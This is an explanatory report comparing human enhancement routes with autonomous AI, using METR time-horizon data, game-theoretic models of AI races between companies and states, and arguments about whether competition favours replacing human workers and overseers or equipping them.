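The United States is some way behind on approvals. In November 2026, the Food and Drug Administration allowed Neuralink to start LINK, a pivotal trial, which is the large trial a company runs before asking for permission to sell a device. By then Neuralink had implanted more than 30 people. *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* reports that the device is still experimental and that even a successful trial would not automatically put it on sale. The trial is expected to include hundreds of participants and last at least two years, according to the Bulgarian report *Neuralink получи разрешение за изпитания на мозъчните си импланти върху стотици пациенти*. The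 full results therefore can't arrive before late 2028, and they will be about people with ALS. A company that wanted to sell implants as an enhancement would have to start again with healthy participants and a device that benefits them.

### A few IQ points and a twenty-year wait

How much a couple can gain from choosing among embryos depends on how many embryos they have and how well the genetic score predicts the trait.

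Choosing from a hundred embryos instead of ten increases the expected gain by only about 60 percent. The highest of ten random draws from a bell curve is, on average, about 1.54 standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) above the mean, and the highest of a hundred is about 2.5 above.

In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), Shulman and Bostrom assumed that a good enough genetic score would show a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points among one couple's embryos. The best of ten embryos would then be about 11.5 points above the average (1.54 × 7.5), and the best of a hundred almost 19 points above it. They estimated that five rounds of iterated embryo selection would raise IQ by up to 65 points.

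No real score was anywhere near that good. Karavani and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, used the scores that existed and got about 2.5 points. The formula shows why. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points, and full siblings have about half the genetic variance of the general population, so:

gain ≈ 15 × √(share of variance the score explains ÷ 2) × height of the best draw

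For a score that explains 5 percent of the variance and a couple with five embryos, this gives 15 × 0.158 × 1.16, or a little under 3 points. Karavani and colleagues also tested scores for height in large families with adult children. In most of these families, the child with the highest score was not the tallest.

Scores have improved since. In October 2024, The Guardian reported that an American company, Heliospect Genomics, was telling customers they could gain more than six IQ points. With ten embryos, that would require a score that explains about 13 percent of the variance in IQ. Okbay and colleagues (2022), who analysed the DNA of three million people, built a score about that strong for schooling, which explains 12 to 16 percent of the variance in how long people stay in school. But part of that predictive power comes from the home. Parents who carry the favourable variants also tend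 to have more money and more books, which benefit their children whichever variants they inherit. Between siblings, who share a home, the effect of the score was only about half as large, and embryo selection is a choice between siblings. Six points is therefore an optimistic figure, and nobody can check it until the children are old enough to take tests.

Even if the estimate is right, a gain of six IQ points would move a child from the middle of the population to about the 66th percentile. That would be nice to have, but it is far below the level of the best human experts. The case for selection is stronger for a whole society. If every child gained six points, about three and a half times as many people would score above 145, where one might look for future scientists. But nearly all parents would have to conceive through fertility treatment.

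An embryo that a couple chooses at the end of 2026 becomes a baby in 2027, a graduate in about 2049 and a trained researcher in the mid-2050s. Children selected using a better score invented in 2030 would reach each stage four years later. Iterated embryo selection would be the exception, because it could produce a large gain within a single childhood, but it needs eggs and sperm made from ordinary cells. In 2025, researchers in Oregon made human eggs from skin cells and fertilised them, but the resulting embryos had abnormal chromosomes and few survived six days.

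Gene editing so far works on single faults. In 2025, doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby, KJ Muldoon, with an editing drug designed to correct one misspelt letter in his DNA that had left his liver unable to process ammonia. Intelligence depends on many letters. Lee and colleagues (2018) found 1,271 variants associated with years of schooling, each typically linked to less than two extra weeks. An editor would have to change about a hundred of them to add three years of school, even if the effects added up and every variant were the real cause of the difference, when often the cause is another letter nearby.

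Each edit also carries a risk. Zuccaro and colleagues (2020) used the standard cutting method on human embryos and found that the cells often lost part or all of the targeted chromosome. Newer methods change a letter of DNA without cutting both strands and should be safer, but no one has come close to showing a hundred accurate changes in an embryo. Editing adults would avoid the wait for a child to grow up, but the editing tool would have to reach billions of neurons in a brain that has finished developing.

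### From a fly to a human brain

Zanichelli and colleagues divide work on brain emulation into recording what neurons do, mapping how they connect, and simulating the result. Progress on the three has been very uneven.

Brain mapping has progressed as far as insects. In *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, Dorkenwald and colleagues (2024) counted 139,255 neurons and about 50 million connections in the brain of a female fruit fly. Computers traced the cells through the images, but people had to correct the mistakes, which took about 33 person-years. A human brain has around 86 billion neurons, some 600,000 times as many. At the same rate, the corrections alone would take 20 million person-years, so software will have to do nearly all of them. AI is improving quickly at this kind of work, so this part of mapping could speed up a great deal.

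Imaging is harder to speed up because a machine has to slice and photograph tissue. Shapson-Coe and colleagues (2024) imaged a cubic millimetre of human cortex, and the pictures filled 1.4 petabytes, or 1,400 one-terabyte drives. A whole human brain is more than a million times bigger. The next large target is the mouse brain, which is about 500 cubic millimetres. In 2025, the MICrONS consortium finished a map of one cubic millimetre from the part of the mouse brain that handles vision.

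Simulating enough neurons is the least difficult part of copying a human brain. Lu and colleagues (2024), in China, simulated 86 billion, as many as a person has. But they estimated the wiring from medical scans, which can't show single cells, so their model is the size of a human brain but doesn't reproduce any particular person's.

To turn the map into a simulation, researchers also need to know how each cell and connection behaves. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists published their wiring in 1986. Forty years later, there is still no simulation that everyone accepts as a faithful copy of the worm, because the diagram shows which neurons are connected but not how strongly, or how the connections change as the worm learns. To find that out, researchers have to record many living neurons, and in humans they can do so only in a few patients who are already having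 brain surgery.

### How long a task can AI finish alone?

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has the most useful single measure of autonomy. Its staff collect tasks, mostly in software, and time how long skilled people take to do each one. They then give the same tasks to a model and find the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a "50 percent time horizon" of one hour completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour, though it may finish them in minutes. It completes more of the shorter tasks and fewer of the longer ones.

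*Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) lists time horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (released in March 2023), 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (early 2025), and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025). Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and found a time horizon of at least 16 hours.

The horizon has doubled about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. METR later corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 percent. The UK's AI Security Institute calculated a doubling time of about four months for a stricter version of the measure that requires success 80 percent of the time.

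METR also warns that the measure is unreliable above 16 hours because it has too few tasks of that length, so the chart can't show whether progress has sped up or slowed down since the spring of 2026. Going from 16 hours to 160, roughly a month of full-time work, takes a little over three doublings. If the earlier trends continued, AI would reach 160 hours in about April 2027 at four months per doubling, or around the end of that year at the slow historical rate of 196 days. The much-debated choice between these trends changes the date by eight months.

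None of this shows that AI has passed human experts across a broad range of their work. Most employers would not keep a worker who failed half the time. METR's tasks also come with clear instructions and clear criteria for success, while a lot of expert work is finding out what the client needs. A month-long horizon in software would be very important, but it would not show whether the same system can run a court case or a hospital ward.

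This is partly why some informed people expect a much longer wait. The Forecasting Research Institute (2026), in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, asked its panel when AI would do better than 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. That is close to the standard for "first" in this dispute, but stricter because it covers every such occupation. Assuming it happens before 2100, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster, someone with an outstanding forecasting record, said 2047. Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of neural networks, thinks language models are not a viable path to human-level intelligence. Toby Ord, a philosopher who has studied the economics of AI training, expects progress to slow appreciably from 2027.

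By contrast, in July 2026 the median forecast of about 1,900 forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus was that the first general AI system would arrive in October 2032, using a less demanding definition. The Forecasting Research Institute has also said that recent test results suggest its own median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

Autonomous AI is close to certain to arrive before humans can be enhanced to keep up on the shorter forecasts, and likely to on the longer ones. If AI takes until 2032, children whose parents choose their embryos today will be five years old, and Neuralink may only just be selling its first product to people with ALS. If AI takes until 2050, those children will already be working, and implants will have had more than twenty years to improve. AI would still probably come first, because with present genetic scores the selected children would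 be only slightly cleverer than they would have been otherwise.

The routes also differ in how long a developer has to wait to learn from a mistake. An AI company can train a new version, test it and start on the next within months, and the main limit is how many chips it can get. An implant team needs a surgeon, a volunteer and a year of follow-up. Someone who improves a genetic score for intelligence has to wait for a child to grow up. Competition doesn't cause these delays, which would slow a laboratory with no rivals just as much.

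| Route | Latest result | Next step | What sets the pace | Dates that informed people give |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-computer interfaces | Cursor control at the speed of a mouse; 75 words a minute in one participant | A trial with hundreds of ALS patients, lasting at least two years | Surgery and clinical trials | Musk: faster than speech "in a few years"; Millidge: working interfaces for merging with AI within a few decades |
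| Embryo selection and gene editing | About 2.5 IQ points by Karavani and colleagues' estimate; over 6 by one company's claim | Better scores; eggs made from ordinary cells; safe editing at many sites | The time a child takes to grow up | Today's selected embryos start work in the late 2040s; radical enhancement in "the next several decades" |
| Whole brain emulation | Complete wiring of a fruit fly's brain | A complete mouse brain | Scanning tissue and recording living neurons | Even odds by 2064, from a 2008 roadmap |
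| Autonomous AI | Half of software tasks that take a person at least 16 hours | Month-long tasks, and tests long enough to measure them | Computing power | Metaculus: 2032; Forecasting Research Institute: 2047 to 2050, if before 2100 |

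## Why would rivals take the faster route even if they fear it?

Rivals may take a route they all fear because a developer that waits gives up the prize for arriving first and still faces the danger if someone else goes ahead. Several economists and philosophers have modeled this reasoning mathematically. In most of their models, rivals race unless the harm of a catastrophe is large enough compared with the prize. How large it has to be depends heavily on how long they would have to wait, and waiting for human enhancement would take a very long time.

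### Why knowing your rivals can make things worse

Armstrong and colleagues imagine several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of precaution, s, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Its score is c − s, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

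A team that wins safely scores 1, and a disaster gives everyone 0. A team whose rival wins safely scores 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the teams don't care who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for a team as a disaster.

The next step is to find the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team would want to change on its own. Suppose there are two teams with full enmity, and capability ranges from 0 to 2, so that talent can matter twice as much as dropping every precaution. The formulas in the paper then give these risks of disaster:

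| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

If two teams know nothing about their capabilities, each expects to win half the time, and dropping precautions risks turning those wins into disasters. A team that learns it is weak has less to lose, because it would rarely win without dropping precautions. When everyone's capability is public, the danger comes from close races. The stronger team always wins, but it has to drop precautions until the other team gains nothing by dropping more. If it is 0.3 points ahead in capability, its precaution level falls to 0.3, which means a 70 percent chance of disaster.

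Adding teams usually raises the risk because each team has a smaller chance of winning and so less to lose by taking risks. The exception is when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own strength. Adding teams doesn't raise the risk then, because only weak teams take risks and the best of many teams is rarely weak.

If enmity (e) falls from 1 to 0.5, the risk with five teams that know nothing falls from 60 to 20 percent. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest building trust between groups, sharing discoveries and merging projects.

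Ignorance about a rival's strength can be dangerous in ways the model leaves out. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles. Two countries that misjudge each other's strength might go to war because both expect to win.

### One lab's restraint compared with a rule for all

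Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three AI companies racing through the "takeoff period", which starts with an AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, the race takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common rule that set the pace for all three companies, chosen to maximize their combined gain, would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the risk to 6 percent.

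The difference comes from how much a month's delay must reduce the danger before a company will accept it. Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, a running total in which 0.01 means roughly a 1 percent chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, a month's delay costs the companies only the interest on their future profits, which he sets at 3 percent a year, or 0.0025 a month. They accept the delay if it lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 0.0025.

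A company deciding alone counts only a third of the hazard its own speed adds, because its two rivals bear the rest. That triples the hurdle to 0.0075. Slowing down also hurts its chances of becoming the market leader, which raises the hurdle much further:

hurdle for a racing company = (3 × 0.0025) + (0.075 × 2 × 0.5) = 0.0825

In the second bracket, 0.075 is how much a month's head start improves a company's odds against a rival, 2 is the number of rivals, and 0.5 is the prize's share of everything the companies could gain. A racing company therefore accepts a month's delay only if that delay removes 33 times as much danger as the common rule requires.

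One company that slows down alone reduces the risk much less than a rule that binds all three. If it slows to the pace the rule would set, the other two cut the share of computing power they spend on research from 50 percent to 35 percent, and the risk falls from 75 percent to 57 percent. That is about 27 percent of the reduction the rule would achieve. Safety audits without a speed limit, such as those in the White House Accord of September 2026, leave each company with as much to gain from speed as before.

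These figures are illustrative, not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing companies spend half their computing power on research, and set the strength of competition in his model to produce that result. The model therefore can't prove that competition makes companies race this fast. It can only show how much slower they would go under other rules if the assumptions were right.

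The results also depend on how dangerous racing is. If racing carries a 25 percent risk instead of 75 percent, the common rule lowers the risk by 21 percentage points instead of 69. By Gan's averaged measure, the contest for the prize then accounts for 44 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule, down from 65 percent. The rest of the gap comes from companies ignoring the danger they impose on each other.

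His most surprising result is that if every company immediately published everything it learned about making AI more capable, all of them would slow to the pace of the common rule, because nobody could get ahead. This doesn't contradict the table above, where teams learn how strong their rivals are but don't gain that strength themselves. In practice companies publish late and keep some of their research private, so part of the race would remain.

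### When a state would rather wait

A government might pause for purely selfish reasons. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but a win by racing carries a 15 percent chance of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses can still win, and its AI is then safe.

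The main change from the older model is that catastrophe can be far worse than losing. C is the harm from a catastrophe relative to the value of a safe win, so C = 3 means a catastrophe is three times as bad as a safe win is good. Four situations can result. In "Preemption", both states race. In "Safe Harmony", both pause whatever the other does. In "Trust", each pauses if it is sure the other will, and otherwise races. In "Subversion", the leader pauses and the laggard races.

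If its rival is pausing, a state does best to pause too when

C ≥ (W ÷ 0.15) × (1 − exp(−0.15 ÷ σ)) × (rival's chance of winning if both pause) − 1

Here W is the winner's advantage, from 0 (none) to 1 (winner takes all), and σ is how uncertain the result is for given levels of capability. For two equal states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the formula gives about 1.6. A second formula, for a state whose rival is racing, gives about 8.9. So both states race if C is below 1.6 and both pause if it is above 8.9. Between those values, each state's choice depends on whether it trusts the other to pause.

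Restraint gets easier if the outcome is less certain or the gap between winning and losing is smaller. When σ rises to 0.2, the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners no longer reliably wins the race. If σ stays at 0.1 but the loser of a safe race keeps 30 percent of the winner's payoff, the thresholds are about 0.8 and 5.9.

When one state has a large lead, the state behind may be much harder to persuade to pause. Suppose the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both paused. With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the leader would pause whatever its rival did once C passed about 1.4, since it would probably win anyway. The rival would race whatever the leader did until C reached about 3.6.

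It isn't clear that the two leading countries, the United States and China, are racing for the same thing. Rendall and colleagues note that a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project in 2024 to acquire human-level AI, but they argue that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, the United States could provoke a race with a country that might have been willing to pause.

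The paper by Roussel and colleagues has not been peer reviewed, and some of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. That doesn't affect the algebra, but it is a reason to be careful with their claim that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI. As evidence, they cite open letters, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes that several governments founded. A safety institute costs little, so founding one is weak evidence that a government would give up a lead in AI. Roussel and colleagues themselves think there is only limited room for a moratorium at present.

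### How people behave in a small race

The models assume players calculate carefully, which real people often don't. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired strangers online to play companies in a technology race. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward one and a half steps and earned more immediately. After five rounds, each further round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

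The player who had gone furthest won a bonus worth £2. But a winner who had played Unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with the share of Unsafe choices, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. Of the 471 people recruited, 340 finished, and the main analysis covers 338.

Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They also expected a separate test of people's appetite for gambling to predict who played Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. Players chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time in both the 60 and 90 percent groups. Players in the 10 percent group, which the researchers added later, chose it 64 percent of the time.

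They then looked for other patterns, and the strongest was imitation. In one version of the analysis, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often mainly after rounds in which both had played Safe, and this was statistically significant only when the analysis also accounted for each player's first move. After choosing Unsafe, players were, if anything, less likely to choose it again when they were behind.

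Every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show whether people would have been more careful without one. A setback in the game also hurt only the winner, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt everybody. The imitation still modestly supports the idea that one developer's haste makes others hurry, but we can't infer much about how a government would behave from a game played for £2.

### What a twenty-year wait does to restraint

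In this research, the players choose between speed and safety, or between building AI now and later, but none can choose to enhance humans instead. The closest Armstrong and colleagues come is to suggest favouring technologies in which cutting corners gains little. The models explain why rivals might rush, but they don't show that rivals would choose autonomous AI over brain implants or embryo selection.

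A slow route through human enhancement would differ from an ordinary pause mainly in its length. The following example, which does not come from any of the papers, illustrates why that matters. Two rivals each choose Fast (build autonomous AI now) or Slow (wait for enhanced humans). A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 0, and a catastrophe is worth −C to each rival. Each Fast project independently has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and Slow has none. If only one rival chooses Fast, it wins the race. If both make the same choice, each has a 50 percent chance of winning.

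Suppose for now that the slow route takes no longer to pay off. The first player's expected payoffs are:

| | Rival plays Slow | Rival plays Fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Play Slow** | 0.5 | −0.15C |
| **Play Fast** | 0.85 − 0.15C | 0.361 − 0.2775C |

In the bottom right cell, both projects are safe with probability 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225, and the player then wins half the time, which is worth 0.361. The chance that at least one project fails is 1 − 0.7225 = 0.2775.

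If the rival plays Slow, waiting is better when 0.5 is more than 0.85 − 0.15C, which means C has to exceed 2.33.

If the rival plays Fast, waiting is better when −0.15C is more than 0.361 − 0.2775C. This simplifies to 0.1275C > 0.361, or C > 2.83.

When C is below 2.33, both players race, even though both would be better off if neither did. When C is 2, for example, each gets 0.5 if both wait and −0.19 if both race. But if only one races, that player gets 0.55 and the other gets −0.3. When C is between 2.33 and 2.83, each does best by copying the other, so both racing and both waiting are stable outcomes. Above 2.83, each does best by waiting, whatever the other does.

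These thresholds are low. A player with C = 3 would be just willing to trade a certain safe loss for a gamble with a 75 percent chance of victory and a 25 percent chance of catastrophe. If the catastrophe is human extinction, most people would surely want much better odds. So two governments that really believed the risk of extinction was 15 percent would have good reason to wait.

For a government that thinks the risk is 1 percent, the same calculation gives thresholds of 49 and 49.5, so it might race even if it considered catastrophe forty times as bad as victory is good. The race may therefore depend less on fearful rivals trapping each other than on at least one rival who isn't very afraid.

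Suppose the slow route takes 20 years longer, roughly the time a selected embryo needs to grow up. Most people value a gain in 20 years less than the same gain today. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, compounded continuously as in Gan's model, a prize of 1 in 20 years is worth 0.549 today. If both players wait, each one's half is worth 0.274 today.

Leaving the waiting rival behind still pays 0.85 − 0.15C, because the AI arrives now. That beats 0.274 until C reaches (0.85 − 0.274) ÷ 0.15, or about 3.84. The longer the wait, the higher this threshold climbs:

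| Extra years on the slow route | Breaking ranks pays until C reaches |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.33 |
| 5 | 2.80 |
| 10 | 3.20 |
| 20 | 3.84 |
| 40 | 4.66 |

The threshold against a rival who is already racing stays at 2.83, because the AI then arrives now whatever the player does. Without the wait, there was a range of C in which trust was enough to keep both rivals from racing. That range disappears once the wait exceeds about five and a half years. With a 20-year wait and C between 2.83 and 3.84, each would rather race if the other waits and wait if the other races. In the stable outcome, one of them races alone, much as in the "Subversion" situation, although here the two start out equal.

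Trust can't solve that, because a player who is certain that the rival will wait has even more reason to go ahead. The rivals would need some way to punish whoever breaks the agreement. The 3 percent rate is also a favorable assumption for the slow route. A politician who cares only about results while in office would place no value on a prize 20 years away, and so would gain from going ahead while the rival waits until C reaches 5.67.

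More rivals also make waiting harder. Five equal players would each have a one-in-five chance of winning the distant prize, which raises the 20-year threshold from 3.84 to 4.93.

Rivalry explains only part of this. A developer with no competitors would get the whole prize either way, so without a delay it would always choose the safe route. With a 20-year delay, Slow is worth 0.549 to it and Fast is worth 0.85 − 0.15C, so impatience alone would lead it to build the AI now if C were below about 2. Adding one rival raises that threshold to 3.84.

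### If second place is nearly as good

The calculations so far assume that the winner takes everything. Suppose instead that the loser of a safe race gets 0.8, perhaps because it can soon buy or copy the technology. If the slow route takes no longer, two players who wait get 0.9 each on average, while a player who races ahead gets at most 0.85. Waiting is then better however small C is. Waiting is also better if the rival races, because a safe second place is worth more than a share of a more dangerous race.

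The 20-year delay undoes part of this. Mutual waiting is now worth 0.9 × 0.549, or 0.494, and going ahead alone has a higher payoff until C reaches about 2.37. The other player still prefers to wait and receive 0.8. Below that threshold, then, the two no longer race, but one of them still builds autonomous AI early. Reducing the winner's advantage makes a reckless race less likely, but it can't make people patient enough to wait for human enhancement.

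### Does staying out make anyone safer?

In the most pessimistic of these models, fear does not restrain rivals at all once a race has begun. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a catastrophe that hits everybody equally doesn't affect a country's decision to race. A country that stays out suffers just as much if its rival's AI goes wrong, so it might as well try to win.

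A small change to the example reproduces this result. Suppose only the project that finishes first can cause a catastrophe, so that two Fast projects carry a combined risk of 15 percent instead of 27.75. Joining a rival's race then has an expected value of 0.425 − 0.15C, while staying out has an expected value of −0.15C. Joining is therefore better by 0.425, however bad the catastrophe is. Both players still race when C exceeds 2.83, even though they then expect to end up worse off than if they had lost without a catastrophe.

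Whether Tan is right depends on whether one country's restraint lowers the total risk. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, restraint lowers the risk because a state that pauses may still win, and its AI would be safe. In the original version of the example, restraint lowers the risk because one dangerous project is safer than two. A country that waited 20 years for enhanced humans would have almost no chance of beating a rival that built AI now. This case is closer to what Tan assumes. But the country could still reduce the danger by not adding a second project, especially if AI systems can cause a disaster before anyone finishes the race.

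Abraham, Kavner and Moon found earlier that rivals can settle on cooperation if the harm from catastrophe exceeds the first mover's gain. Tan attributes his different result to timing, since they study the decision to start a race and he studies one already under way. In the changed example too, if C is high enough, two rivals who are both waiting have no reason to start, but two who are both racing have no reason to stop.

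Tan's remedies are to share the prize with the loser or to make developers liable for the harm they cause. Either could work even after the race has begun, because both change what a player gets by racing. Appealing to the shared danger would not work, because the players in his model already know about it and race anyway. For rivals to hold back until humans can be enhanced, they would have to agree to do so before the race starts, or someone would have to change the payoffs afterwards.

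## Does competition reward replacing people or equipping them?

Competition rewards equipping people as long as they improve on what the AI would do alone. Once they no longer do, or they take too long, a rival gains by leaving them out. By one account, chess reached that point about ten years after a computer first beat the world champion; by another, it took at least seventeen. Most jobs have not reached it, because they include tasks that software still does badly. But at one software company that uses AI heavily, people already check a much smaller share of the work.

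Human-AI teams are the mildest form of the human-integration path. Anyone can start using an AI tool today, so these teams avoid the twenty-year wait that makes restraint so difficult in the models. But it is difficult to keep a person in charge of the tool once competitors have stopped doing so.

### From tool to agent

The best-known argument that people won't stay in charge comes from Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A tool AI gives a person information, while an agent AI acts on the information itself. For example, map software calculates the fastest route and displays it, while a driverless car makes a similar calculation and drives. Holden Karnofsky, who proposed tool AI as a safer design in 2011, pointed out that developers can usually separate the calculation from the action and leave the action to people. But that separation also makes it easy for a competitor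 to build an AI that takes the action itself.

Gwern's economic argument is that the person becomes a bigger obstacle as the AI gets faster. Suppose an AI takes 54 minutes to prepare a loan decision and a bank employee takes 6 minutes to approve it. The AI then improves and the employee doesn't:

| Speed of the AI | AI's time | Employee's time | Total | Gain in speed from dropping the approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
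| As now | 54 min | 6 min | 60 min | 1.1 times |
| 10 times faster | 5.4 min | 6 min | 11.4 min | 2.1 times |
| 100 times faster | 0.54 min | 6 min | 6.54 min | 12 times |

At first, the bank has little reason to drop the approval. By the last row, the approval takes up 92 percent of the time, and a bank without it makes twelve decisions for every one its rival makes. Gwern adds that a large enough gain in speed or cost can justify replacing the person with an AI that is worse in other ways.

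He also argues that agents become more intelligent, because a system that can act can choose what to look at and learn from the results. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, first learned to predict human players' moves. It became superhuman only after playing against itself and reaching positions that were not in the human games. Language models are a partial counterexample, since they learned most of what they know by predicting a fixed collection of text. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler argued that specialised tools would win economically despite the advantages of agency. Developers have nevertheless turned language models into agents, some of which can now finish tasks that take a person two days. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, gives the simple explanation that agents make business sense because users want them.

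Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop adoption of agents. Speed also matters more in some businesses than in others. A high-frequency trading firm that waits for a person to approve each trade will lose to one that doesn't, but a couple having a will drawn up would hardly notice if their solicitor spent six minutes reading it.

### Why managers may prefer to replace people

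Managers may find it easier to replace people than to equip them, even when equipping them would create more value. In *The Turing Trap*, Brynjolfsson (2022) describes how this could become permanent. As machines that imitate people take over their work, workers lose bargaining power and become too weak to change the situation.

Engineers like to copy human abilities because they know those abilities are possible. Managers can swap software in for a single task, compare the cost before and after, and leave the rest of the business alone. They usually have to reorganise the work to equip people well, and the benefit is harder to measure. The tax system also favours replacement. A firm with a thousand employees pays payroll taxes and its employees pay income tax, while a firm that earns the same profit without employees generates neither. In 2021, the top federal tax rate in the United States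 was 37 percent on wages and 20 percent on long-term capital gains.

Few of these incentives depend on competition. A monopolist would also like the tax saving and the easy comparison, so much of the bias towards automation would remain even if rivals agreed to slow down.

Brynjolfsson still thinks that equipping people is worth more in the long run. He imagines that Daedalus, the inventor of Greek myth, had automated all the work of ancient Greece. The Greeks would have had plenty of pots and leisure, but their machines would still have treated the sick by bleeding them. Most of the economic value created since then comes from new goods and services, and 60 percent of people now work in occupations that did not exist in 1940. He and two colleagues examined 950 occupations and found none in which machine learning could do every task. They published the study in 2018, before modern language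 models, so it is poor evidence about what AI can do now.

### What policy and prices can change

In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) reply that the direction of AI depends on incentives, which governments can change. They also think AI is better suited to helping people than to replacing them. A fully automatic system has to be right nearly every time because nobody is there to catch its mistakes, whereas an assistant can make quite a few and still be useful to an expert who notices them.

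They illustrate the choice with three imaginary tools for aircraft maintenance. One is so easy to follow that "any kid with a screwdriver" can do the repairs. Another helps a trained technician decide which tests to run. Both tools keep a person involved, but the person using the first contributes no expertise and isn't in charge of anything.

According to Acemoglu and colleagues, firms invest too little in tools like the technician's. Skilled workers who are hard to replace can demand a share of the profits, so managers have a reason to make them replaceable even if the firm then produces less. Acemoglu and colleagues propose taxing labour and software more equally, offering prizes for research, and using the government's buying power, among other remedies. In American health care, public insurance paid 43 percent of the $4.9 trillion spent in 2023. Subsidies and penalties have already raised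 the share of the country's hospitals with electronic records from about 10 percent to nearly 100 percent in less than a decade.

Taxes can lead a firm to automate a task even when software costs more than a person before tax. Suppose a task costs $100 before tax whether a person or software does it, and the tax is 25 percent on labour and 5 percent on software. The firm pays $125 for the person and $105 for the software, so it automates even if the software costs up to 19 percent more before tax. Equal tax rates would remove that bias, but they wouldn't save the job if the software's price fell to $10. Tax reform changes the firm's choice only when the pre-tax costs are close, which will happen less often if AI keeps getting cheaper.

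The economist Joshua Gans, in *wtf is pro worker ai*, doubts that anyone knows what "pro-worker AI" means. AEI's *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026) argues that technology affects jobs in ways too messy for a government to plan. The example of electronic records only partly answers this objection, because it is easier to make hospitals adopt a technology than to control how it affects their staff.

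Acemoglu and colleagues concede that organisations expecting machines to exceed all human abilities within a few years would see little point in investing in tools for workers. They doubt such machines are close. Their case for collaboration is therefore strongest if AI remains unreliable for a long time.

### How long people helped at chess

Chess is a well-documented case of people losing their value in a team with computers. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The following year, Kasparov and Veselin Topalov played the first match in which both players could consult a computer, and drew 3–3.

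From 2005 to 2008, the PAL Group in Abu Dhabi sponsored eight "freestyle" chess tournaments, which allowed any kind of help, including several computers or a grandmaster. When four players were left in the first tournament, ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) concluded that the strongest chess player in the world was a grandmaster with a computer. Four days later, ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reported that the winners were two amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, who used three computers and beat teams of strong grandmasters. Their own ratings were 1685 and 1398, which is ordinary club level, so they presumably won by using the computers better than the grandmasters did. Hydra, a chess supercomputer, did not reach the quarter-finals.

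By 2007 the advantage was shrinking. Nickel's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* reports that a program running on 32 processors and playing on its own came first in the qualifying stage of the sixth tournament. But it came only sixth in the final, which the program's author, Vasik Rajlich, won with his wife Iweta, an International Master.

*Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* used a later, stronger program to grade 850 freestyle performances and almost as many by computers alone from the same years. Freestyle players took 85 of the top 100 places for how often they chose the stronger program's move, but their mistakes were slightly larger on average than the computers' mistakes.

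Accounts differ on when human-computer chess teams lost their advantage over software alone. Gwern dates the turning point to around 2007, when teams increasingly lost because of human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking the wrong square. But History of Information's *The First "Advanced" or "Freestyle" or "Centaur" Human & Computer Chess Event* names a team of humans and software, Intagrand, as the best freestyle player in 2014. Both could be right if most people had become a burden by 2007 but a few excellent teams kept an edge for longer. Depending on the account, the advantage lasted about two years or at least nine after the first freestyle tournament. According to Gwern, people now contribute mainly by preparing the opening moves.

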